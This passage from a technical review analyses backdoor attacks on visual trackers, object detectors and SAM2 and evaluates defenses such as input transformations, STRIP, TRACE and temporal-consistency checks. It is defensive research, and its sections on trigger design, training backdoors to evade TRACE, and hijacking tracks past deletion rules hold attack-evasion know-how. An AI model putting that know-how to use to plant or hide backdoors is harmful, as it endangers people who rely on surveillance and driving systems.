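Color jitter changes a frame's colors without moving any objects. Li and colleagues tested it on OTB100 with a SiamFC++ tracker containing the FSBA backdoor, randomly changing the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of every frame by up to 0.4. With the trigger in the first frame only, precision was below 40 percent in every case, compared with 25.52 percent without jitter, so the recovery share was at most 26 percent. Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, left triggered precision below 30 percent, for a recovery share of at most 8 percent. Stronger noise also lowered precision on clean videos.

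BadTrack was even less affected. Huang and colleagues applied the same four kinds of jitter to VOT2018 videos and tracked them with a backdoored SiamRPN++. No kind of jitter restored the score on triggered videos, and stronger hue or saturation jitter lowered the scores on both triggered and clean videos. Gaussian noise gave the same result. A customer who used these transformations as a precaution would get worse tracking on ordinary videos and no protection against this backdoor.

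The choice of trigger explains part of this failure. FSBA's trigger is a black-and-white square and BadTrack's is a chessboard pattern. Pure black and white have no hue or saturation, so changing either property alters the object and the background but not the trigger. Changing brightness or contrast can affect the trigger, but most of the difference between its black and white parts remains. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), reducing brightness by 40 percent turns white into 153 and leaves black at 0. Reducing contrast by 40 percent around a middle gray gives about 204 and 51. In both cases, the black and white parts still differ by 153, or 60 percent of the original difference. Increasing brightness or contrast doesn't reduce the difference, because values can't go below 0 or above 255.

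Noise has a similar problem. The strongest noise in both experiments had a standard deviation of 25, a tenth of the difference between black and white. Averaging over a 4-by-4-pixel patch reduces that standard deviation to about 6.

Color jitter would have a better chance against a colorful trigger. Huang and colleagues trained BadTrack with one, and it cut the AUC on triggered LaSOT videos to 9.13 percent, compared with 19.51 percent for the chessboard trigger. But they tested jitter only on the default attack.

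Random jitter can also create a color mismatch between frames, which can harm a tracker but not a classifier. If each frame gets its own random hue, a red car can be green in the template and blue in the search region. Li and colleagues describe their transformations as random for each image, so some of the lost performance may come from this mismatch. A defender could avoid it by choosing one random color change at the start and applying it to the whole video.

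How often a transformation has to disable the trigger depends on which frames contain it. In FSBA's one-frame mode, the trigger is in the template, so cleaning the first frame would be enough, and changes to later frames can't remove it. BadTrack leaves the template clean and puts the trigger in every later frame. Huang and colleagues also tried putting it in only some of these frames, and the attack on OSTrack was much weaker even when every second frame had the trigger. A transformation that disabled BadTrack's trigger half the time might therefore restore a good deal of performance. Jitter restored none in any of the tests on SiamRPN++, which suggests that it rarely disabled the trigger.

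Neither group tried blurring the frames. BadTrack's trigger has sides 15 percent of √(wh) long, or about 7 pixels on a 60-by-40-pixel object. A blur of a few pixels would merge its black and white squares into gray but leave the object's outline visible. Blurring would have less effect on a plain white square, which Huang and colleagues also used successfully as a trigger, although it was weaker than the chessboard.

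### Compression and blur on SAM2

Zhang and colleagues, who developed BadVSFM, tested a wider range of changes on SAM2 to see whether the backdoor would survive physical conditions such as poor light or a moving camera. A defender could also apply several of these changes. The table shows the percentage of triggered frames for which SAM2 returned an empty mask.

| Change | Clicks | Boxes | Masks |
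|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 93.1 | 42.7 |
| Color shift | 92.0 | 93.3 | 42.1 |
| Noise over the whole frame | 92.6 | 92.8 | 55.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 76.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 89.9 | 89.8 | 38.3 |
| Motion blur over the whole frame | 85.7 | 77.9 | 41.4 |
| Local motion blur | 73.8 | 63.0 | 27.0 |
| Trigger at half size | 76.4 | 75.9 | 36.3 |
| Trigger 75% covered | 68.1 | 66.0 | 35.7 |

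The most effective changes act on the trigger itself, so a defender would need to know where it is. Of the changes that don't require this knowledge, motion blur over the whole frame helped most, lowering the success rate with boxes from 93.1 to 77.9 percent. Gaussian blur had a weak effect, but the trigger here was a square of one solid color, so that result may not hold for a chessboard pattern.

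Heavy compression made the attack look much stronger, especially with mask prompts. Compression this severe can destroy the object's edges, so it may have caused some of the empty masks by itself. Running the same compressed videos without the trigger would show how many.

### STRIP and the entropy of a label

STRIP, a classifier defense that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to recognize triggered images instead of repairing them. The defender blends the incoming image with N other images, one at a time, and classifies each blend. A clean stop sign blended with a picture of a dog should give an uncertain result. If the stop sign carries a trigger, the classifier tends to return the adversary's label with confidence, whatever the other picture shows. The defender measures the uncertainty as the average entropy

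H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_y pₙ(y)·log₂ pₙ(y)

where pₙ(y) is the probability of label y for blend n, and flags the image if H is unusually low.

Suppose a classifier has four labels. If the blends of a clean image get probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.85 bits. If the blends of a triggered image get 0.97 for the adversary's label and 0.01 for each of the others, the entropy is 0.24 bits, so a threshold of 1 bit separates the two images.

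Suppose a detector with the same four classes finds ten objects in a street scene, and a trigger makes it label one pedestrian as a car. Nine boxes have an entropy of 1.85 bits and the tenth has 0.24, so the average is 1.69, close to that of a clean scene. Using the lowest entropy in the image instead could cause false alarms, because detectors recognize some ordinary objects, such as stop signs, with great confidence in almost any setting. A clean scene with a stop sign might also have a minimum of 0.24.

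If the backdoor makes the pedestrian vanish, only the nine ordinary boxes remain. Their average and minimum are both 1.85, so the image passes as clean.

A category-agnostic tracker has only two labels, object and background. If it gives its best candidate a 99 percent probability of being the object, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and at 60 percent it is 0.97 bits. Low entropy here just means the tracker has found a good match for the template.

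Measuring how much the box moves between blends doesn't solve the problem. A clean tracker should keep finding the object under a faint overlay, so the horizontal centers of its boxes in five blends might be 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, with a standard deviation of 1.4 pixels. A tracker with the TAT backdoor, which follows the trigger, might be just as steady, while one with FSBA might jump between several wrong objects. A defender who treated stability as suspicious would flag the clean tracker and miss the one with FSBA.

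Zhang and colleagues report that STRIP could not reliably detect BadVSFM, even though the attack seems like a better candidate for STRIP because its output is always the same empty mask. With STRIP in place, the attack success rate was 97.9 percent with clicks, 92.2 with boxes and 53.0 with masks, no lower than without a defense. STRIP may fail because blending also hides the objects in clean frames, so SAM2 may return stable empty masks for those too. An empty mask is also correct when the object has left the frame.

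These success rates are a strange way to judge STRIP, which flags inputs and doesn't change the model. A fair test would report how many triggered and how many clean frames it flagged. The overlap with the true masks on clean video also rose from 0.556 to 0.834 with clicks, which flagging alone should not cause. The result is close to the one for Spectral Signatures, and Zhang and colleagues may have used STRIP in the same way, to filter the training data before training further. If so, the figures are weak evidence of how well STRIP recognizes triggers in use.

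### Detector Cleanse

*BadDet* (Chan et al., 2022) adapted the idea to object detectors with Detector Cleanse, which overlays features from clean images on each detected object and measures the entropy of the prediction for that object. Because it examines each object separately, normal results for other objects don't mask an abnormal one.

Detector Cleanse still needs a detected object and a list of classes over which to compute the entropy. According to the TRACE paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, it also assumes that the defender knows the details of the attack, including the criterion for deciding that a prediction is suspicious. A defender rarely knows this in advance. On a tracker, it would have the same difficulty as STRIP.

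### How TRACE perturbs a scene

TRACE (transformation consistency evaluation) is designed for object detectors. The defender needs only the detector's boxes and confidence scores and some publicly available images, not knowledge of the attack, the training data or the model's weights. TRACE combines two tests, one for triggers that produce a false detection and one for triggers that make the detector miss objects.

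The test for false detections works because detectors use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a detector recognized a banana largely by the green plants around it, and its confidence fell when they blended in a picture of a fire. A trigger that creates a "ghost" person depends much less on its surroundings, because training has linked that exact pattern to the class "person". The researchers placed several objects and one such trigger on 10 different backgrounds. The confidence for the trigger stayed nearly constant in all three detectors they tried, while that for the real objects fluctuated.

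TRACE blends the entire image with a series of background pictures, because cutting out every object and pasting it onto new backgrounds would be slow. The backgrounds have an opacity of 15 percent, so the objects remain clearly visible. The defender records the confidence for each object in each blend and calculates its variance. The lowest variance of any object becomes the score for the image. In one example with 50 backgrounds, the variance for a trigger was 0.008, or a standard deviation of about 0.09.

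Stop signs would also cause false alarms here, because they look so alike that detectors barely need context to recognize them. TRACE therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its predicted class and excludes the object from the calculation if the two are similar enough.

To find triggers that make objects vanish, TRACE pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many positions in the image and records how confidently the detector finds it. On a clean image, the confidence is high almost everywhere, but it drops sharply near such a trigger, which suppresses detections around it. If the stop sign covers the trigger completely, the confidence recovers, and the vanished object may reappear. High variance in confidence across positions is therefore suspicious, unlike in the test with backgrounds, where low variance is suspicious.

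The final score is

T = s(V_probe) − s(V_background), with s(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ)

and the defender flags the image if T exceeds a threshold. V_probe is the variance from the stop-sign test, which counts both changes in the sign's confidence and newly detected objects. V_background is the variance from the background test.

With a threshold of zero, the rule simply flags an image whenever V_probe is larger than V_background. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that this setting still gave a better average F1 score than Detector Cleanse with its best thresholds. (F1 combines the share of flagged images that really are triggered with the share of triggered images that the method flags.)

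The formula gives the two tests unequal influence. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, and s(V_background) can range only from 0.50 to 0.56. If the defender applies the formula as written, the background test can change T by at most 0.06. The defender needs that test to catch ghost detections, so small random differences in the stop-sign test could hide them.

### Results on object detectors

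Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested TRACE against seven attacks on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and DETR, a detection transformer. The table gives TRACE's AUROC for telling triggered images from clean ones with YOLOv5 on MS-COCO. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | TRACE | Detector Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Creates a false object | 0.913 | 0.650 | 0.729 |
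| Regional misclassification | Relabels a nearby object | 0.932 | 0.590 | 0.474 |
| Global misclassification | Relabels every object | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.525 |
| Object disappearance | Makes an object vanish | 0.880 | 0.692 | 0.503 |
| Luo and colleagues' attack | Makes objects vanish | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.472 |
| Clean-image backdoor | Makes objects vanish | 0.817 | 0.662 | 0.578 |
| Detector Collapse | Makes every object vanish | 0.968 | 0.730 | 0.493 |

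TRACE averages 0.90, Detector Cleanse 0.66 and STRIP 0.54. STRIP does best on the attack that creates a false object, where the trigger adds a stable detection of its own. It is close to chance when the attack makes objects vanish, as the street-scene example would suggest. It does no better when the attack relabels objects, even though these still have boxes, perhaps because the other boxes in the image dilute the signal.

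Changing every pixel of an image in the same way also failed. SCALE-UP, a classifier defense that does this, averaged 0.47 in the same setting. Its AUROC on the clean-image backdoor was between 0.28 and 0.37 on every detector and dataset with a legible comparison, so it usually rated triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. That attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary objects such as a person and an umbrella, was also the hardest of the seven for TRACE.

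TRACE was less accurate on DETR, with an average of 0.82 on both MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC. This may matter for newer trackers, many of which also use transformers.

An AUROC of 0.90 is also less reassuring in video than in a balanced test. Suppose a defender catches 90 percent of triggered frames and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. The share of alarms that are correct is 90 percent when half of the frames are triggered, but less than 1 percent when one frame in a thousand is. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, so in the second case this defender would get about 10,800 false alarms. Comparing results across frames could remove many of them if the errors aren't the same in every frame.

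TRACE also requires a lot of computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose 30 backgrounds and 50 images with pasted stop signs as a compromise between accuracy and speed. Including the original image, the detector runs 81 times per image, or 2,430 times per second for video at 30 frames per second. They list the extra time among TRACE's limitations.

### An adversary who knows about TRACE

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade TRACE. They added a term to the training objective that pushes each of the two variances toward the same value on triggered and clean images, and varied the term's weight.

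With very little weight on evasion, TRACE still had an AUROC of 0.85–0.94 against the three attacks. With the most weight, its AUROC fell to about 0.6, but the attacks' success rates also fell, from 89–98 percent to 58–73 percent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that evasion conflicts with the backdoor itself and that TRACE is resistant to adaptive attacks.

That conclusion is too favorable. At an intermediate weight, the attack that makes objects vanish succeeded 75 percent of the time while TRACE's AUROC was 0.58, not far above guessing. Many adversaries would accept that trade-off. Missing a pedestrian in three quarters of the frames is a serious failure for a driving system, even if the component that links boxes into tracks can bridge some of the gaps.

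### What TRACE would need on a tracker

In tracking by detection, a defender can apply TRACE without changing the detector, but must run the detector 81 times per tested frame. A tracker that follows one marked object would need a different version of TRACE. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested only still-image detectors, and the experiments on FSBA and BadTrack include no method for flagging triggered frames. Cheng trained a version of TAT to evade a defense based on input perturbation, but that defense was not TRACE.

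The background test first requires a confidence score that varies more for clean objects than for triggers. A detector's confidence in "car" depends partly on whether there is a road, and the test relies on this. A tracker's score depends on how well a candidate matches the template, so the score for a clean, distinctive object could vary as little as the score for a trigger. A score measured after the cosine window also changes with the object's distance from the last predicted box, so the defender would need the raw score map, which a commercial service is unlikely to provide.

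The stop-sign test looks easier to adapt. A tracker looks for a stop sign only if the user has marked one, but it should find copies of the object in the template. The defender could paste copies at different places in the search region and read the score at each. On a tracker with the BadTrack backdoor, a copy beside the trigger might score lower than one further away, and a copy that covers the trigger might score normally again. But copies also compete with the real object and with one another, so the defender would have to measure on clean trackers how much the scores vary for that reason alone.

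Time is a tighter constraint than in an offline test. Checking even one frame per second would add 80 runs to the usual 30, almost quadrupling the tracker's computation, and a drifting box can still lose a small object long before the next check. A Siamese tracker can compute the template's features once and reuse them, while a one-stream transformer has to process the template again in every run.

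FSBA is harder to handle because the trigger may already be in the template. Every pasted copy would then contain the trigger too, and the defender would have no clean copy for comparison. Repeating the test on later frames wouldn't help, since they all use the same template.

A defender could instead test the template by covering small parts of it. For an object of 60 by 40 pixels, the template is about 100 pixels wide and FSBA's trigger is about 20. A gray square 25 pixels wide, moved in steps of 12 pixels, would need 49 positions to scan nearly all of the template. At each position, the defender would run the tracker on the same later frame and compare the boxes. If covering one small region changes the box dramatically, that region may hold a trigger. This check is practical because it runs only once per video, and a tracker that processes 30 frames per second would finish it in under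 two seconds.

The check could also flag clean templates. Covering the number on a football player's shirt might make a benign tracker switch to a teammate, which would look much the same as removing a trigger. Running the check on benign and FSBA-backdoored SiamFC++ trackers, with and without the trigger in the first frame, would show how often it flags clean templates.

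## Temporal-consistency checks

A car in a video doesn't double in size or cross half the frame in a thirtieth of a second. Temporal-consistency checks use regularities like this to test whether a tracker's output could describe a real object. They don't need a list of labels, and the simplest don't need the model's weights, so a customer of a commercial tracking service could run them on the bounding boxes the service returns.

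Researchers designed the main temporal checks to make trackers more accurate, or to catch adversarial examples and sensor spoofing. No published work seems to have tested any of them on a backdoored tracker. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) suggests comparing detections across frames to find triggers that work only from some views or positions, but its advice concerns object detectors. The case for using temporal checks against FSBA and BadTrack is inferred from how the attacked trackers fail over time.

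### How the failures unfold

When only the first frame contains FSBA's trigger, a backdoored SiamFC++ may switch objects, return a box of the wrong size, or fail only temporarily. Li and colleagues don't report how often each of these happens, so their results can't show what share of the failures a check for sudden jumps would catch.

A trigger in a single frame can disrupt tracking even in a long video. LaSOT's test videos average about 2,500 frames, and a trigger in the first frame alone lowers the AUC of SiamFC++ to 16.39 percent, compared with 49.96 percent for a benign tracker. With the trigger in the first tenth of the frames, the AUC is 5.56 percent. Because the tracker keeps the first frame as its template, it may never behave normally. A temporal check then has no normal stretch of video to use as a reference, and the only reliable box is the one the user drew.

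BadTrack usually needs the trigger to stay in view. Huang and colleagues tested this on LaSOT with a backdoored OSTrack, using the version of the attack that leaves annotations correct. They put the trigger either in the first N frames after the template, with N between 100 and 1,000, or in one of every M frames, with M between 2 and 10. In both experiments the damage grew with the number of triggered frames, but even at N = 1,000 or M = 2 it was much smaller than with the trigger in every frame.

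The size of the effect suggests that the tracker recovers quickly. OSTrack's AUC is 68.85 percent without the trigger and 17.49 percent with it in every frame after the first. If the tracker failed only in triggered frames, triggering every second frame would give an AUC of about 43 percent, halfway between the two. Huang and colleagues published curves rather than numbers, and the lowest points appear to be around 40 percent. If one triggered frame usually made the tracker lose the object permanently, the AUC would be far lower.

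In BadTrack, a constant trigger does the most harm and may cause only one abrupt change, when it appears. After that, the tracker can follow a similar object, or the half of the object without the trigger, as steadily as it would follow the right one. Huang and colleagues rarely saw the tracker repeatedly lose and regain the object under a constant trigger. A trigger that keeps appearing and disappearing does less harm and can make the box hop back and forth, which is easy to notice.

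### Limits on motion and size

The simplest check compares each box with the one before. If the box at time t has its center at (x, y), width w and height h, and a prime marks the values from the previous frame, the defender can compute

d = √[((x − x′)/w′)² + ((y − y′)/h′)²]

r = √[(w·h)/(w′·h′)]

Here d is the distance the box moved, measured in box widths and heights, and r is the factor by which its linear size changed. The defender flags the frame if d exceeds a limit or r falls outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.25.

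Suppose a tracker is following a car whose box is 60 pixels wide, and the box jumps to another car 90 pixels to the right. Then d is 90/60, or 1.5. By comparison, a car 4.5 meters long that crosses the view at 60 kilometers per hour moves 0.56 meters between frames at 30 frames per second, so d is 0.56/4.5, or about 0.12. A limit of 0.3 would easily separate the jump from the car's normal motion.

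A slow drift is much harder to flag. The car at 60 kilometers per hour moves about 7 pixels per frame, and a drift of only 5 pixels per frame is enough to lose an object of this size in under a second, so any limit on box speed that allows the car also allows the drift. Limits on size change have the same problem. If a box shrinks by 3 percent per frame, r stays at 0.97, but the box is half as wide after 23 frames. The defender can also compare boxes a second or more apart, but real objects change a good deal in that time as they turn or move away.

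The check should include the user's own box. FSBA can make the box grow or shrink in the first frames after the template, so a baseline made only from the first ten predicted boxes would have the wrong size built into it. The check should also allow for camera movement, because a jerk or a zoom changes every box at once. The defender can estimate the background's motion and subtract it.

A stricter version predicts where an object should be and compares the prediction with what the system detects. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) did this for laser scanners in cars. Its method, 3D-TC2, had a 98 percent success rate and 91 percent recall in detecting fake cars that an attacker had injected into the scan, and it processed 41 scans per second. The attacker has to fabricate realistic motion for an injected car, whereas a backdoored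 tracker starts on a real object and may switch to another real object, whose motion is already plausible.

An adversary can also make the error smooth. TAT's box moves from the object to the trigger, so an adversary can keep the jump small by bringing the trigger close to the object before the switch. Gu and colleagues' attack moves the box along a chosen path. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) shows that even a fixed pattern can cause gradual errors. As the viewing angle changes, the printed camouflage shifts a vehicle's predicted 3D box coherently from frame to frame, and the false motion makes a self-driving system brake unnecessarily. This is an adversarial attack without a backdoor, but a printed backdoor trigger also changes in appearance as the camera moves.

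### Tracking backward

Following a person forward through a video and then backward from the last frame should lead back to the same person. Researchers have used this idea to detect tracking failures since at least 2010. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *BackTrack*, use it to decide when a tracker should update its template. Updating helps when an object changes its appearance, but an update taken from the wrong object makes the tracker follow that object from then on. BackTrack works as follows:

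1. The tracker runs forward for N frames and crops a candidate template from its box in the last one.
2. Using the candidate as its template, a tracker runs backward through the same frames.
3. BackTrack counts the frames in which the forward and backward boxes have an IoU above 0.5. It also computes their IoU in the earliest frame, where it requires 0.9.
4. If the two runs agree well enough, the tracker adopts the candidate. Otherwise it keeps the old template and tries again later over a longer stretch.

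Lee and colleagues built the method to improve accuracy, and it raised OSTrack's AUC on LaSOT from 71.1 to 73.3 percent. A defender could use it against backdoors by treating a rejected candidate as an alarm. Suppose BadTrack's trigger appears halfway through the stretch and the box moves to a similar object nearby. The candidate then shows the wrong object. The backward run follows that object to the earliest frame, where its box misses the original box.

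The method as published would probably miss an FSBA trigger in the first frame. If the forward run follows the wrong object from the second frame on, the backward run can follow the same object back and match the forward run almost everywhere. The defender has to compare the end of the backward run with the user's box instead of the tracker's earliest prediction. With that change, the check should also catch boxes of the wrong size. A box that covers half of the object has an IoU of 0.5 with the user's box, and one shrunk to half its width and height has an IoU of 0.25, both far below 0.9.

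Slow drift could still go undetected if the defender checks one stretch at a time. A 60-pixel-wide box can move sideways by about 3 pixels before its IoU falls below 0.9. If every stretch allows that much error in the same direction, the box can leave the object completely after 19 stretches. Tracking back to the first frame catches this drift, but it takes more computation as the video gets longer, and the object may have changed so much that a benign tracker fails too.

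If both runs use the same network, the backward run has the same backdoor and can make the same mistakes when the trigger stays on the object. BackTrack can use a smaller tracker for the backward run to save time. If that tracker was trained separately on clean data, the check becomes a test of whether two models agree.

*AViTMP* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CycleTrack, which applies a similar test to the tracker's choice of object. The tracker stores earlier frames, and when the scene contains several plausible candidates, it picks the one that is most consistent between the current frame and a stored one. CycleTrack is also meant to improve accuracy, in this case when objects look alike, and not to stop attacks. It could plausibly help against BadTrack, because switching to a look-alike is one of the most common failures that BadTrack causes.

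Tang and colleagues also let their tracker replace its first reference frame, which most trackers keep for the whole video. This could remove an FSBA trigger that appeared only in the first frame, provided the tracker is still on the object when it takes the new reference. If the box has already moved to something else, the update makes the error permanent.

### Comparing an object's class with its motion

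PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether an object moves like the class the detector assigned to it. A pedestrian's bounding box is usually tall and narrow and changes slowly, while a car's is wider and can grow quickly as the car approaches. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, predicts the object's class from only the positions and sizes of its recent boxes. If the detector labels the object a pedestrian but the boxes look like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

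PercepGuard originally flagged 99 percent of attacks and 5 percent of ordinary tracks, according to *FlyTrap* (2025), which describes a physical attack on camera systems that follow a target. Later tests by other researchers were less favorable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 sequences in which an attack made a detector mistake cars for pedestrians. The original rates would give an F1 of about 0.97 with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary tracks. The lower score may understate what PercepGuard can do, because *Fight Fire with Fire* promotes a competing defense and its test sequences were difficult to construct.

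Attacks that keep the boxes plausible are a more serious problem. In *FlyTrap*'s tests, PercepGuard used the last ten boxes and flagged only 2.8 percent of cases when the attack was designed to look consistent, a rate lower than its original false-alarm rate. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted the boxes only slightly, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

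These attacks are all adversarial, but the comparison with backdoors is fairly direct because PercepGuard checks only boxes and classes, not what caused an error. It might catch a backdoored detector that relabels a pedestrian as a car, but it has no box to check if the trigger makes the pedestrian vanish. If FSBA moves a tracker from one car to another, the class and the motion still match.

A category-agnostic tracker also doesn't supply a class. The defender can run an object detector on the same video and use the class of the detection that overlaps most with the tracker's box. *FlyTrap* matched boxes this way to test VOGUES, which also checks human poses, on single-object trackers. The matching fails for objects whose classes the detector doesn't cover, such as the rarer animals and tools in GOT10K.

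### Comparing predictions in neighboring frames

Neighboring frames show nearly the same scene, so a model's predictions for them should be nearly the same. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) uses this principle to protect video classifiers from adversarial perturbations. Its method looks for inconsistency between adjacent frames, then tries to remove the perturbation by reducing noise within each frame and over time.

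Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, look for adversarial frames using optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves from one frame to the next. *PAT*, a later paper on detecting adversarial videos, describes the general procedure. The defender uses the flow to build an artificial version of the current frame from an earlier one, runs the model on it, and checks whether the result is consistent with the rest of the video. An adversarial perturbation depends on the exact values of many pixels, so moving them tends to destroy it, and the model then makes different predictions for the real and artificial frames.

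Xiao and colleagues report that the detection rate barely changes against an adversary who knows about the detector. Each check takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 0.033 seconds, so the slowest checks could cover only one frame in 12.

The attacks in those tests used perturbations too small for a person to see. But optical flow moves a printed trigger along with the object it is stuck to, so the artificial frame contains a slightly distorted trigger in the right place, and the model probably makes the same wrong prediction on both frames. FSBA with a trigger in the first frame only is no easier to catch, because the later frames are clean and the error comes from the template. The comparison should work best in the frame where a trigger first appears, because the artificial version of that frame is made from an earlier frame without the trigger.

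If the trigger appears in the first frame but not the second, comparing the two frames' features could help reveal it. An object hardly moves between these frames, so the defender can crop both at the user's box and run the crops through the backbone. FSBA should make the two sets of features very different, as it did in Li and colleagues' measurements on SiamFC. This test takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the tracker's weights and fails if the trigger stays on the object, as a printed one normally would.

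*AD²* (2026) proposes training a network to recognize inconsistencies instead of writing rules for them. Its detector for self-driving cars uses successive frames and the overlapping views of three cameras. The extra cameras could help against a printed trigger that works only from certain angles, since the model might detect the object in one camera's view but miss it in the next. But the method learns from examples of attacks, which a defender rarely has for an unknown backdoor.

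### Confirming and deleting tracks

Tracking-by-detection systems already contain a temporal check. The component that links boxes into tracks usually predicts each object's next box with a Kalman filter, which extrapolates from the object's recent position, size and velocity. Because detectors make mistakes, the system starts a new track only after it has found an object in H frames in a row, and deletes a track only after R frames without a match. Until then, it continues the track using the predicted boxes, so an attacker gains little by hiding an object for a frame or two.

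Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) write in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that an attack that makes objects vanish has to succeed at least 98 percent of the time over 60 consecutive frames to affect the track, and that no attack on a detector has done so. The figure comes from *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), in which Jia and colleagues set R to 60 for video at 30 frames per second. Hiding an object in 59 of 60 frames leaves one detection, which keeps the track alive, so the attack has to do better than 59/60, or 98.3 percent.

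The number was therefore calculated from one choice of R, and no experiment found a threshold there. An attack that succeeds in 98 percent of frames doesn't automatically delete the track, because deletion requires 60 consecutive misses. If frames were independent, the probability of missing all 60 frames in a given stretch would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 percent.

But a video contains many such stretches, and the attack needs only one. The table shows how long an attack would take on average at 30 frames per second if frames were independent. The last column covers an object that carries the trigger from the moment it enters view, in a system that confirms a track after three consecutive detections.

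| Success per frame | Chance that 60 given frames are all misses | Average time until the system deletes an existing track | Average time until it confirms a new track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 30% | 4 seconds | 71 minutes |
| 95% | 4.6% | 14 seconds | 4.7 minutes |
| 90% | 0.18% | 3 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 80% | 0.00015% | 30 hours | 5 seconds |

So the deletion rule's protection increases gradually as the attack's success rate falls below 98 percent. At 95 percent, the attack would still delete an existing track in 14 seconds on average, which is fast enough to matter to a surveillance system, though perhaps too slow to affect a car about to brake. At 80 percent, the rule protects the track almost completely.

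The rule doesn't protect an object that doesn't yet have a track. In that case, the confirmation rule helps the adversary, because a few scattered detections aren't enough to start one. An attack that succeeds in 90 percent of frames would need three minutes to delete an existing track, but it could keep a new object, such as a pedestrian who wears the trigger from the start, untracked for 37 seconds. The confirmation rule does help against triggers that create false objects, but only if the false detections flicker.

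A single detection may also not be enough to continue a track. The Kalman filter assumes steady motion, so if a person turns or stops during a long gap in detections, the predicted box keeps moving in the old direction. When the detector finds the person again, the new box may not overlap the predicted one, and the system can treat the person as someone new.

### Why a fixed trigger breaks independence

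Treating frames as independent is a poor model of a printed or worn trigger, because whether the trigger works depends on distance, angle and light, which change little in a thirtieth of a second. If it works in one frame, it will probably work in the next, and its failures will tend to come in groups. Grouped failures leave longer unbroken runs of missed detections between them than the same number of scattered failures would.

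The videos in *CIS-BA* are the best evidence on this point. Its trigger is a spatial relationship between two objects, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the adversary creates the backdoor by changing only the labels of suitable training images. The researchers filmed nine videos with a phone at 60 frames per second and measured success per frame, as the share of frames containing the trigger in which the detector missed the person.

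With a steady trigger, this share averaged 99.7 percent for YOLOv3 and 98.8 percent for YOLOv8. Both averages are above 98.3 percent, a level that Jia and colleagues said no earlier attack had come near. When the umbrella's position varied, the averages were 95.4 percent for YOLOv3 and 95.9 percent for YOLOv8. The experiments tested only detectors, so they don't show how a complete tracking system would have behaved.

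In four of the six videos with a steady trigger, however, YOLOv8 missed the person in every frame. The shortest of the four has 660 frames, or 11 seconds, so a system that deletes tracks after two seconds without a match would have lost the person in all of them.

In a fifth video, the person turned through a full circle and YOLOv8 missed them in 96.46 percent of 1,140 frames, or all but about 40. The longest run of misses could be anywhere from about 27 frames (less than half a second), if the detections were evenly spread, to 1,100 frames (18 seconds), if they all came together at the start or the end. An attack with this success rate could therefore be harmless or complete. The detections probably came in groups, since the angle changed gradually.

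*CIS-BA* gives one direct sign of grouping. In the video with the least reliable results, the attack failed in the frames where the umbrella was close to the edge of the range that counts as a trigger. An umbrella held near that edge could also make the person appear and disappear repeatedly, which a temporal check would be more likely to detect. Researchers could settle this by publishing the longest run of misses for each video alongside the average, or by running a standard tracker on the existing detections.

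### Attacks that need only a few frames

The deletion rule assumes that the attacker tries to hide an object for a long time. Jia and colleagues showed that moving the object's box is much more efficient. Their tracker-hijacking attack erases the correct box and puts a false one slightly to the side, close enough that the system accepts it as the same object. This gives the Kalman filter a false velocity, so the predicted boxes move away from the object even after the attack stops. Across 20 video clips, the attack needed to fool the detector in only two or three consecutive frames on average.

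A limit on box motion would have trouble catching this attack, which works only if the false box lies near the predicted one. But Wang, Man and colleagues point out that Jia and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on digitally altered video with a single tracked object, and that one patch would have to erase a box and create another at the same time. A backdoor might do this more easily than an adversarial patch, since the adversary can train the detector to move the box when the trigger appears.

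Wang, Man and colleagues attack the pairing of boxes with tracks and leave the detector alone. An attacking person or vehicle moves close to another and changes speed so that the system gives the attacker's identity to the other one. In simulation, this worked every time against SORT, a simple and widely used tracker, when the attacker knew the algorithm. It succeeded up to 93 percent of the time against five newer trackers. People who performed simplified versions in the real world succeeded up to 45 percent of the time. Because the boxes are correct and the motion is real, a check on either would find nothing wrong.

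*Out of Sight, Out of Track* argues that internal state helps propagation-based trackers resist short attacks but makes them more vulnerable to long ones. Combining evidence from many frames weakens a disturbance in a single frame, but once the stored state is corrupted, the error passes to later frames. Conventional tracking by detection compares boxes afresh in every frame, which limits how far an error can spread. The paper's adversarial attacks lowered HOTA, a 0-to-100 score combining detection and identity accuracy, by up to about 30 points.

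SAM2's memory has a similar weakness. Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, added a faint adversarial perturbation only to the frame in which the user marks the object. Tracking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.836 to 0.076. Perturbing every frame, with a strength limit twice as high, lowered it only to 0.420. The marked frame stays in SAM2's memory, much as FSBA's trigger stays in the template.

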